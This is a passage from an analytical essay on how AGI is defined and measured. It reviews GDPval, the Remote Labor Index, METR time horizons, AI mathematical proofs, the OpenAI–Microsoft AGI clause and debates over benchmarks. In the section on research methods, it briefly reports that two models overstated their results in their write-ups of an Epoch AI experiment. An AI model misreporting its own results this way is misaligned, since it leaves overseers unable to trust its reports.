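However, a company could retrain its model every few months on new tasks. If the retraining kept pace with changes in work, the system might outperform people at most paid work and still cope badly with anything its makers had not prepared it for. It would meet the Charter's definition but do poorly by Chollet's. The economic definition therefore supports neither side of the dispute, because it specifies a result without limiting how much preparation a system may have.

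### GDPval

OpenAI introduced its own test of paid work, GDPval, in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) as part of its mission to make AGI benefit everyone. To build the test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task is to produce something like a report, a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and takes an expert about seven hours.

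Other experts in the same occupation grade the work by comparing a model's version with a professional's, without being told which is which. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which they judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. Individual verdicts are fairly noisy, since the experts agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time.

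A score of 84.9 per cent doesn't mean GPT-5.5 could do 84.9 per cent of these people's work. GDPval leaves out physical tasks, conversations with colleagues and customers, confidential data, specialised company software, and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. The model also receives full instructions and has one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that, in real life, finding out what needs doing often takes effort.

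In one experiment, researchers cut the task instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, removing hints about where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. This suggests that some of its success had depended on someone else defining the task, although people would probably do worse with less information too.

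A one-attempt test also gives no credit for asking a good question. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-search website for somebody changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra asks the right question, which an employer would want to know.

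Employers also need to know how bad the failures are. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing entries most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29 per cent of the entries bad or worse, including 3 per cent that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. GDPval's main score counts all these losses equally.

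### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 finished projects, mostly bought from freelancers. Each includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's work. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another supplies a recorded voice-over for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29.

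Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. They don't use a detailed marking scheme, because in trials some work met every item on the scheme but was still below professional standard.

The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was about 16 per cent, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. Better harnesses may explain some of the increase. The newer models could use more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, and another agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50.

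GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval and 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests compare its work with a professional's. The main difference seems to be the kind of work. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, architecture, animation and sound. Neither is a fair sample of the economy. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve physical labour, dealing with people or waiting for results. It also excludes some programming work, which models tend to do well. Judging whether AI outperforms people at "most" valuable work would require deciding how much weight to give each kind of work.

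The low scores don't prove a lack of flexible competence either. Nearly all the briefs are secret, so they are new to the models, but making an animated advertisement is a familiar kind of job. A model might fail because it can't use the animation software well, just as an adaptable person might.

This work is difficult to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked the newer models correctly, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this.

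### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

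In January 2026, an episode of the podcast AXRP discussed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model spends on them.

The curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *H* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives one half. In its article on Astra, Huxiu reports a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent success, but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. With those two points, *k* is about 0.59, and we can calculate the rest of the curve:

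| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 therefore cuts the horizon by a factor of about ten. Which figure matters depends on the consequences of failure. If a programmer can see at once whether the code works, a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks is very useful, because the programmer can run it again. If nobody will notice a mistake until a customer complains, even 80 per cent may be far too low.

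METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The 50 per cent horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. If the 80 per cent horizon were again about a tenth of the 50 per cent one, it would be roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes, but the ratio varies between models and sets of tasks.

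Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called METR's original measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, and the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. Models could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

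Horizons on companies' own work also appear to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's graph with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the models' horizons from another index of ability rather than using METR's measurements of the same models, so some of the difference may come from the conversion, though only a very large error could explain all of it.

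A long task isn't necessarily unfamiliar. Copying a thousand addresses from paper forms takes days but involves almost nothing new. A time horizon is therefore closer to a score on a broad test than to a measure of flexible competence.

### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence that heavily trained systems can deal with something new comes from mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one dating from 1999. According to Huxiu, the company published 249 pages of manuscripts and formal proofs that a computer can check step by step. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it added two results about the gaps between prime numbers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. This 1859 conjecture, until then perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, has deep consequences for how the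 primes are distributed.

Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature, and OpenAI deleted the post. A formal proof would not have prevented this mistake, because a proof copied from an old paper is as valid as a new one. The same mistake could not happen with the Riemann hypothesis, because a published proof would be too well known to overlook.

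When a model solves a problem like that, we can rule out that it had seen the answer or that a developer had built it in. Evans could write a puzzle-solving method into ANALOGY, but no developer had a method known to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs also come close to the evidence needed on Deutsch's view, since they contain new ideas that survive criticism.

Even so, an open mathematical problem differs from an unfamiliar situation at work. The problem specifies exactly what to prove, the rules of inference never change, and a wrong attempt does no damage. The system can make thousands of attempts, and it has an enormous amount of mathematics to train on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that coding and mathematics have gained most from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets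 a reward for success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder to use for something like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

Finding these proofs takes more than a very large search. There are far too many possible proofs to try them all, for the same reason that Block's machine could not exist, so a system must be good at choosing where to look. Mathematicians also had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis and fixed rules for more than 160 years without being able to prove it.

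A system that finds such a proof has gone well beyond the solutions it learned from, but in an activity for which its makers prepared it thoroughly. Other tasks are unfamiliar in different ways:

| Task | What the system knows at the start | How it finds out whether it is succeeding | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematical problem | Exactly what to prove | It can check each step | The solution |
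| ARC-AGI-3 game | That it should try to win | It sees what each action does | The rules and what counts as winning |
| Freelance project | The client's brief | Mostly by judging its own work | The details of the project |
| New training method for AI | Which result to improve | It runs costly experiments | The method |
| Running a shop | The general aim of the business | Slowly, from sales and bills | Events that nobody listed beforehand |

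Announcements of solved problems rarely include the number of problems the system tried and failed to solve. The successes are still real, but we can't calculate a success rate without that number.

### Research methods and business decisions

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery in AI itself. Researchers had recently invented a better method of training models, and Epoch AI asked two models that had not seen it to invent something as good. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method had produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

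In this test, the models had a clear goal and could measure their progress, so a checkable result isn't always enough. But because each experiment cost money, they could try far fewer ideas than in mathematics.

The comparison with people was also somewhat unfair to the models. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and we don't know how many researchers had tried to find one and failed. Most human experts given the same task and budget might also have fallen well short. Two newer models already had knowledge of the method and did better, but still did not fully solve the task. Difficulty carrying out an idea, as well as difficulty thinking of one, may therefore have limited the first two models.

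In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger part of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents two research questions that people had already investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate reliably how often agents fail, but they illustrate how an agent can complete every technical step and still not produce research that an expert would accept.

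METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

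Running a business requires many decisions that nobody can check immediately. According to Huxiu, an AI agent that managed a small shop in San Francisco by itself lost $62,000 in the first four months. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so without a similar shop for comparison, the loss is weak evidence about the agent's ability. Its mistakes are more informative. The agent fell behind with the rent and approved employees' requests for leave without considering the consequences. Paying rent and arranging leave are ordinary tasks, and a model could probably explain how to do both. The agent may have struggled to notice that a decision mattered when so much else was going on.

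### Comparison with the puzzle tests

Some of this evidence agrees with the results of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on the hidden games and 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, even though the Index's projects look nothing like the games. Both scores may be low because both tests require a long series of actions in which an early misunderstanding can ruin everything that follows. By contrast, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval, which on its own might suggest that the model was close to meeting the economic definition of AGI.

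By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled long-standing mathematical problems but had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can figure out in a few minutes. Alberto found it hard to understand how a model that could work on such problems, and could train a smaller model by itself, could fail at its games.

The standard harness partly explains this, because it discarded the model's reasoning after every move. But even when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning, it completed far less of the public games than its mathematical results might suggest. The games required it to discover the goal, whereas in mathematics it knew what it was trying to prove. That month, GPT-5.6 would have rated very highly under a definition of AGI based on hard academic tests, but not under one based on competence in unfamiliar situations.

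The next model improved greatly at the games but less at office work. GPT-6 Astra raised the ARC-AGI-3 score to 62.7 per cent with the same standard harness. OpenAI reported that scores rose from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but only from 53.6 to 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks. On a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that Sol's work would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons between the two.

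Astra may have been just as capable of the work but stopped before checking it properly. Artificial Analysis noticed that it took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. The results also depend on the version of the test. On Artificial Analysis's own version of AutomationBench, Astra scored 69 per cent and Sol 60, a much smaller gain than OpenAI measured.

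## How researchers and companies choose and change the goal

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, worried that psychologists were producing excellent experiments that did not add up to a theory of the mind. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) lists 59 phenomena that his colleagues were studying, such as chess masters' memory for positions, and 24 either-or questions, such as nature versus nurture. Psychologists wrote many papers on each but seldom settled anything. One puzzle about how people report sounds played to both ears at once had produced hundreds of papers in 18 years.

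People can do the same task in different ways, so Newell told experimenters never to average results across different methods. Suppose five people each learn a rule suddenly, one on the first trial, one on the second and so on. Their average score rises by 20 points per trial, although nobody learned gradually. A benchmark score can mislead in the same way if a model remembers some answers and works out others.

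As remedies, Newell suggested that psychologists build programs complete enough to carry out a whole experimental task, study every aspect of one complex activity such as chess, or write a single program for many small tasks, perhaps those in a standard intelligence test. Language models now take hundreds of tests, so in one sense they meet the last request. But Newell wanted the program to serve as a theory of how people do the tasks, and developers often can't explain how their own models do them. Because he wanted both breadth and knowledge of the method, he fits neither side of the dispute over AGI.

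### Chess as a sport

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study inheritance. John McCarthy also hoped chess would serve AI research in this way, but in the abstract of a talk (McCarthy, 1988) he complained that computer chess had become "more of a sport than a vehicle for science". Programmers looked for faster hardware and clever tricks, and most of their programs never led to a scientific article.

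After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared the field to a genetics in which everyone had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910. He described three things human players do that programmers had given up or never mastered:

- People consider only the promising moves. Programs did this too until about 1969, when programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the early programs sometimes threw out good ones.
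- People notice that a move resembles one that failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, but later ones rejected the same bad moves millions of times.
- People divide the board into regions and think about each. On a board 8 squares by 32, they would play almost as well as usual, while a program that searched the whole board could not look far ahead.

Later events only partly supported McCarthy. He predicted that Go programs would have to be selective, because a position can offer up to 361 moves, and AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned which moves were worth considering. But he also thought that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo had no separate mechanism for it. AlphaGo's developers wanted to win matches too, so a contest can produce more widely useful ideas when faster searching is not enough.

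The historian Nathan Ensmenger argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that the choice of chess shaped AI research in the 1970s. He says chess appealed to researchers partly because it had precise rules, tournaments, a large literature and a public that considered it the height of intellect. The search techniques that won tournaments then drew attention away from more general ideas. Ensmenger adds that the fruit fly had a similar influence on biology, where it suited the study of inheritance and led researchers to neglect embryology. Researchers can't avoid this kind of influence by choosing a different test, but they can change the rules. McCarthy proposed giving each program one second per move on identical machines. The ARC contests also limit computing power, for much the same reason.

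### The common task method

Machine learning researchers took the competitive format of computer chess and applied it to practical tasks. The linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho have described the arrangement, known as the common task method:

1. An organiser publishes examples with the right answers, such as recorded sentences and their transcripts.
2. Teams use these examples to build programs for the same task.
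3. A neutral referee runs every program on examples the teams have not seen and scores them all by the same rule.

Liberman traces the use of common tests to distrust of speech and language research. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to cut most funding for machine translation, and three years later he attacked research on speech recognition. When the defence research agency DARPA returned to speech and language in the 1980s, its manager Charles Wayne insisted on common tests, so researchers could no longer hide a high error rate behind an impressive talk.

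Liberman also noticed that error rates on a common task tend to fall by a fairly constant proportion each year until they level off. With a 20 per cent reduction each year, an error rate of 50 per cent drops to about 16 per cent in five years. Few of the improvements would interest a theorist, but the work accumulates because each team can start from the best earlier result. Newell could not find this kind of accumulation in psychology.

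For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson interviewed researchers, officials and executives, searched archives and analysed publications to find out what this did to the field. They report that before the late 1980s, AI researchers mostly judged each other's work as other scientists do, through peer review, citation and slow agreement, and could weigh accuracy against simplicity or explanatory power. But rival camps disagreed about what thinking is, their projects fell short of their promises, and funders lost patience.

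Benchmarks let researchers put those disagreements aside. A newcomer from statistics could reduce an error rate without having a view on the nature of intelligence, and everyone could see who had succeeded. Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers let outsiders set the field's agenda, and largely because they did. Many scholars had assumed, by contrast, that a science needs freedom to explore in order to advance.

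The focus on benchmarks made research methods less varied. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later abstract on the same history, describes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks were unusually good at raising it. The networks were also hard to understand, so researchers had little besides scores to judge them by. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists methods that faded after about 2014, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. It quotes Koch and Peterson's explanation that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

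Koch and three colleagues found that researchers working on a given task also relied increasingly on the same few datasets, many of them from a small number of elite institutions. Koch discusses the study in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022).

It is difficult to say how much the field lost, because nobody can rerun the history without benchmarks, and some methods may have faded because they worked less well. Koch and Peterson's history also stops in 2021, before models began to prove famous conjectures. Their argument is strongest for qualities that the leading benchmarks did not measure, such as a system's energy use and whether anyone can explain its decisions, because those strengths could not raise a method's score.

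Different benchmarks can favor different approaches. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, larger models gained little, while reasoning models gained a lot. So the narrowness came partly from which benchmarks were prestigious, and a researcher who defines AGI as flexible competence can use the common task method as well as anyone else.

### Whether a benchmark can stand for general ability

The linguist Emily Bender told TechTalks that a children's book based on *Sesame Street* came to mind when she and her colleagues were discussing how researchers treat benchmarks (*Why we must rethink AI benchmarks*, 2021). In the book, Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms of sorted objects, he finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

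In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues criticize researchers for treating high scores on a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general AI. Their main examples are ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language. Any dataset is finite, and particular people collected it for a particular purpose. ImageNet measures how well a program sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, which is a small part of what people do with their eyes. Adding more categories would broaden the test, but it would still be incomplete.

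Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, so benchmark makers can't sample those tasks at random. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them only because the names are drawn at random from a nearly complete list. Benchmark makers choose tasks that are easy to collect and score, so a large set of tests can leave out whole kinds of task without anyone noticing. Every definition of AGI has this problem, including Chollet's, since his formula also averages over a set of tasks that somebody has to choose.

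Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, among others, defend benchmarks for a more modest purpose. In their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), they credit shared datasets with a central role in deep learning's recent progress. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, put many datasets in one public repository so researchers could rank their algorithms on the same data. Deep learning's most striking demonstration came later, in the annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017.

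In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt admits that this success is surprising. Statisticians advise locking test data away, because people who see their scores and try again will gradually fit their methods to the test. Machine learning researchers put the data online and used it for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Recht's experiment with new ImageNet photographs suggests why the mistake did so little damage. Scores fell but the ranking hardly changed, so researchers who had followed the leaderboard had mostly adopted better methods.

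That defence supports comparisons between systems. But to call a system AGI is to claim that it has reached a certain level, and the ImageNet levels did not hold up. David Rein of METR similarly told Science News that companies' benchmark results are reasonable for comparing models but reveal little about what the models can do in the real world. Recht does not extend his defence to tests of AGI. He told the magazine that there was nothing general about ARC, which he called "so specific and weird", and that it did not matter whether models were generally intelligent.

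In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to judge whether each measured what its makers said it did. Around half aimed to measure abstract abilities, such as reasoning, that had no clear and agreed definition. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

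Bean and colleagues also found that some benchmark makers used whatever questions were available. For example, questions from an exam taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so a model that answers them well may still fail when the numbers are awkward. Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmarks were designed and reported, so their findings don't show how wrong any particular score is. But a test for AGI that combines existing benchmarks will also have their weaknesses.

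### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For nearly seven years OpenAI had a commercial reason to care what counted as AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through the companies' public statements and press reports:

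| Date | Standard for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | The Charter's definition, about economically valuable work | OpenAI's statement of its mission |
| July 2019 | None in the announcement | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn the earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | Microsoft's rights |
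| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that a panel of independent experts verifies | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The profit standard's one advantage over the Charter was that people can count profits. But it measured neither breadth nor flexible competence. A company might meet it by earning $100 billion from a coding assistant that could do nothing else. A robot that could cope with any household would never meet it if its makers sold it at cost. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate the profits, so the parties could still have disagreed about how much a system would earn.

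In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Until the panel verified one, Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue and remain the only cloud company to offer OpenAI's models through a programming interface. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's decision or 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would now continue until 2032 even if OpenAI built AGI, so a declaration would matter less than before.

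These terms gave the two companies opposite interests. OpenAI could stop sharing revenue sooner if the panel accepted an early declaration, while Microsoft would gain from a late one. Fletcher and Khan warn that a contractual threshold may reward delay, vagueness about what systems can do, or gradual changes in the definition, even when nothing technical has changed. An independent panel would have reduced the conflict of interest, but it would still have needed a standard. If Chollet and Morris had both sat on it, they could have agreed about everything a model did and still voted differently because they define AGI differently.

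Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who sued the company, had his own reason to want AGI declared early. According to Fletcher and Khan, filings in that case claim that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, OpenAI could have lost the right to license those models to Microsoft.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they rewrote the agreement two months later. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that the term no longer had any contractual effect.

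### The claims of September 2026

At a press briefing before the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He predicted that people would look back on roughly this time, and perhaps on this model, as the arrival of AGI, and ended by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

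When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from *The New Stack* quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI was using it as one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote a few days after the release that "AGI has arrived".

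A year earlier, a declaration by OpenAI could have led to a panel and changed who received its revenue. In September 2026, Brockman could make the claim without either consequence and without naming a standard. The end of the clause may have made it easier to speak, but Astra was also much better than earlier models at using a computer and at unfamiliar games, so the timing doesn't prove that he made the claim because it was commercially convenient.

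Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) asked two Australian specialists for their views. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities" and was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the standards used to define AGI. She argued that the Charter's definition undervalues care and ethical judgement because it depends on what a society chooses to pay for. She also questioned OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory.

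Walsh and Brockman could both be right. Walsh wanted a system to match all human cognitive abilities, while the Charter's standard covers only most valuable work, so a system could meet that standard without proving Walsh wrong. Walsh's bet is useful because people can check it. Astra made only occasional mistakes on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, which would not quite be enough for Walsh to win.

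Brockman put most weight on Astra's control of a computer, which he said often let it fill in forms and move through spreadsheets at superhuman speed. This is weak evidence that Astra meets the Charter's definition, since doing some office tasks very quickly is far from outperforming people at most paid work. Johnson concluded that nobody could judge the claim without a stable definition. That goes a little too far, because each definition in the earlier sections allows at least a rough judgement, and OpenAI could have chosen one.

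### Surveys of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025 that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. But 70 per cent disagreed that AGI research should halt until researchers could fully control such systems. The survey also found that 76 per cent doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

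The 77 per cent figure is weaker evidence against AGI as a goal than it looks. The question contrasted AGI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, which almost everyone wants, and a person could want both. A question that offered the two together might have produced a very different result. The answers also do not show whether respondents understood AGI as broad test performance, flexible competence or the automation of work.

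An earlier survey shows how much that could matter. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They avoided the term AGI and defined two milestones instead:

| Milestone | Definition, in brief | Year by which researchers gave it a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
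| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecasts for these two milestones differ by 69 years. Perhaps respondents who read about tasks imagined separate problems on a computer, while those who read about occupations imagined a surgeon's or plumber's whole day of work. Progress since then has made both forecasts look slow, but if experts give such different forecasts for two nearly equivalent milestones, their answers to a survey that leaves AGI undefined may be about quite different things.

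### Proposals to give up AGI as a goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the field should stop organising itself around AGI. Their 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes six traps. Most of them have examples in the history above:

- **The illusion of consensus.** People who share the word think they share a goal, as Walsh and Brockman might appear to.
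- **Supercharging bad science.** A vague goal makes existing faults worse, such as tests that don't measure what researchers say they do.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** People present a social choice as a technical one. Johnson makes this complaint about "economically valuable work".
- **The goal lottery.** A goal wins because of money, fashion or luck. Chess had a ready supply of tournaments and admirers.
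- **Generality debt.** Developers use a system's generality as a reason to put off deciding what it is for. A company might release a general chatbot, for instance, before anyone has checked whether it gives safe medical advice.
- **Normalised exclusion.** A few experts and companies set the goal, and the people it affects have no say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state more specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. For example, a hospital could ask for a system that finds a certain kind of tumour, agree on how many it may miss, and check the results on its own patients, all without having to decide whether the system is intelligent.

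Hendrycks and colleagues' definition shows one way to answer the first two complaints without giving up AGI. It lists ten abilities and describes the tests, so two people who use it can tell whether they agree, and critics can point to a bad test. But precision doesn't solve the goal lottery, because a precise definition can still direct money towards something that few people would have chosen.

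The history of the term suggests another answer. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". The small group who took up the name AGI used it for work that the field's narrower goals left out. So AGI began as something close to the pluralism that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for. Their complaint is persuasive because so much of the field's money now goes toward a goal that began with a few outsiders.

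Specific goals can also draw attention away from general abilities. A researcher who sets out to detect one kind of tumour has little reason to study how a system could learn a task nobody has planned. Unless someone measures flexible competence directly, the field can't make progress on it or notice when a system has more of it than its makers expected. One general model has turned out to be useful for translation, programming and mathematics, which separate projects might have pursued for years without finding what they had in common.

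Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" but keep a single aim, fast adaptation to new tasks. Fletcher and Khan would keep AGI as a contested subject of research but stop treating it as a milestone that a company can declare. Researchers could then keep studying generality, and companies would gain much less by announcing it.

### Moving the goalposts

People who deny that a machine is intelligent are often accused of moving the goalposts. Musser describes the goalposts moving in both directions. For decades, the field redefined the distinction between people and machines whenever a program mastered chess or Go or learned to chat, but lately the leading companies have been trying to eliminate that distinction.

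Chess is the best-known case of people raising the standard for machine intelligence. In 1950 Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, predicted that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase called chess the supreme intellectual game and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Few people drew that conclusion when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

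Their refusal to accept Deep Blue as intelligent was reasonable if they had learned something from the match. Simon and Chase assumed that good chess requires the abilities behind the rest of human thought, and Deep Blue showed that it doesn't. Some critics had also stated their doubts in advance. Newell admitted in the 1970s, while recommending chess as a subject of study, that "no task is universal", and McCarthy complained about fast hardware nine years before Kasparov lost. Someone who had promised to accept a chess champion as intelligent and added a requirement only after the match would have less of an excuse.

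ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as scores rose, which looks like the same behaviour, but it left Chollet's 2019 definition alone.

The clearest sign that the standard for AGI has fallen is the removal of physical work. According to Science News, many people in the field first expected AGI to do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robots fell behind, they narrowed the goal to anything a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the paid part of that work. This account simplifies the order a little, since OpenAI was already writing about economically valuable work in 2018. There can also be good reasons to leave out physical tasks, because a person who can't move is no less intelligent, but dropping a task mainly because machines are bad at it lowers the standard.

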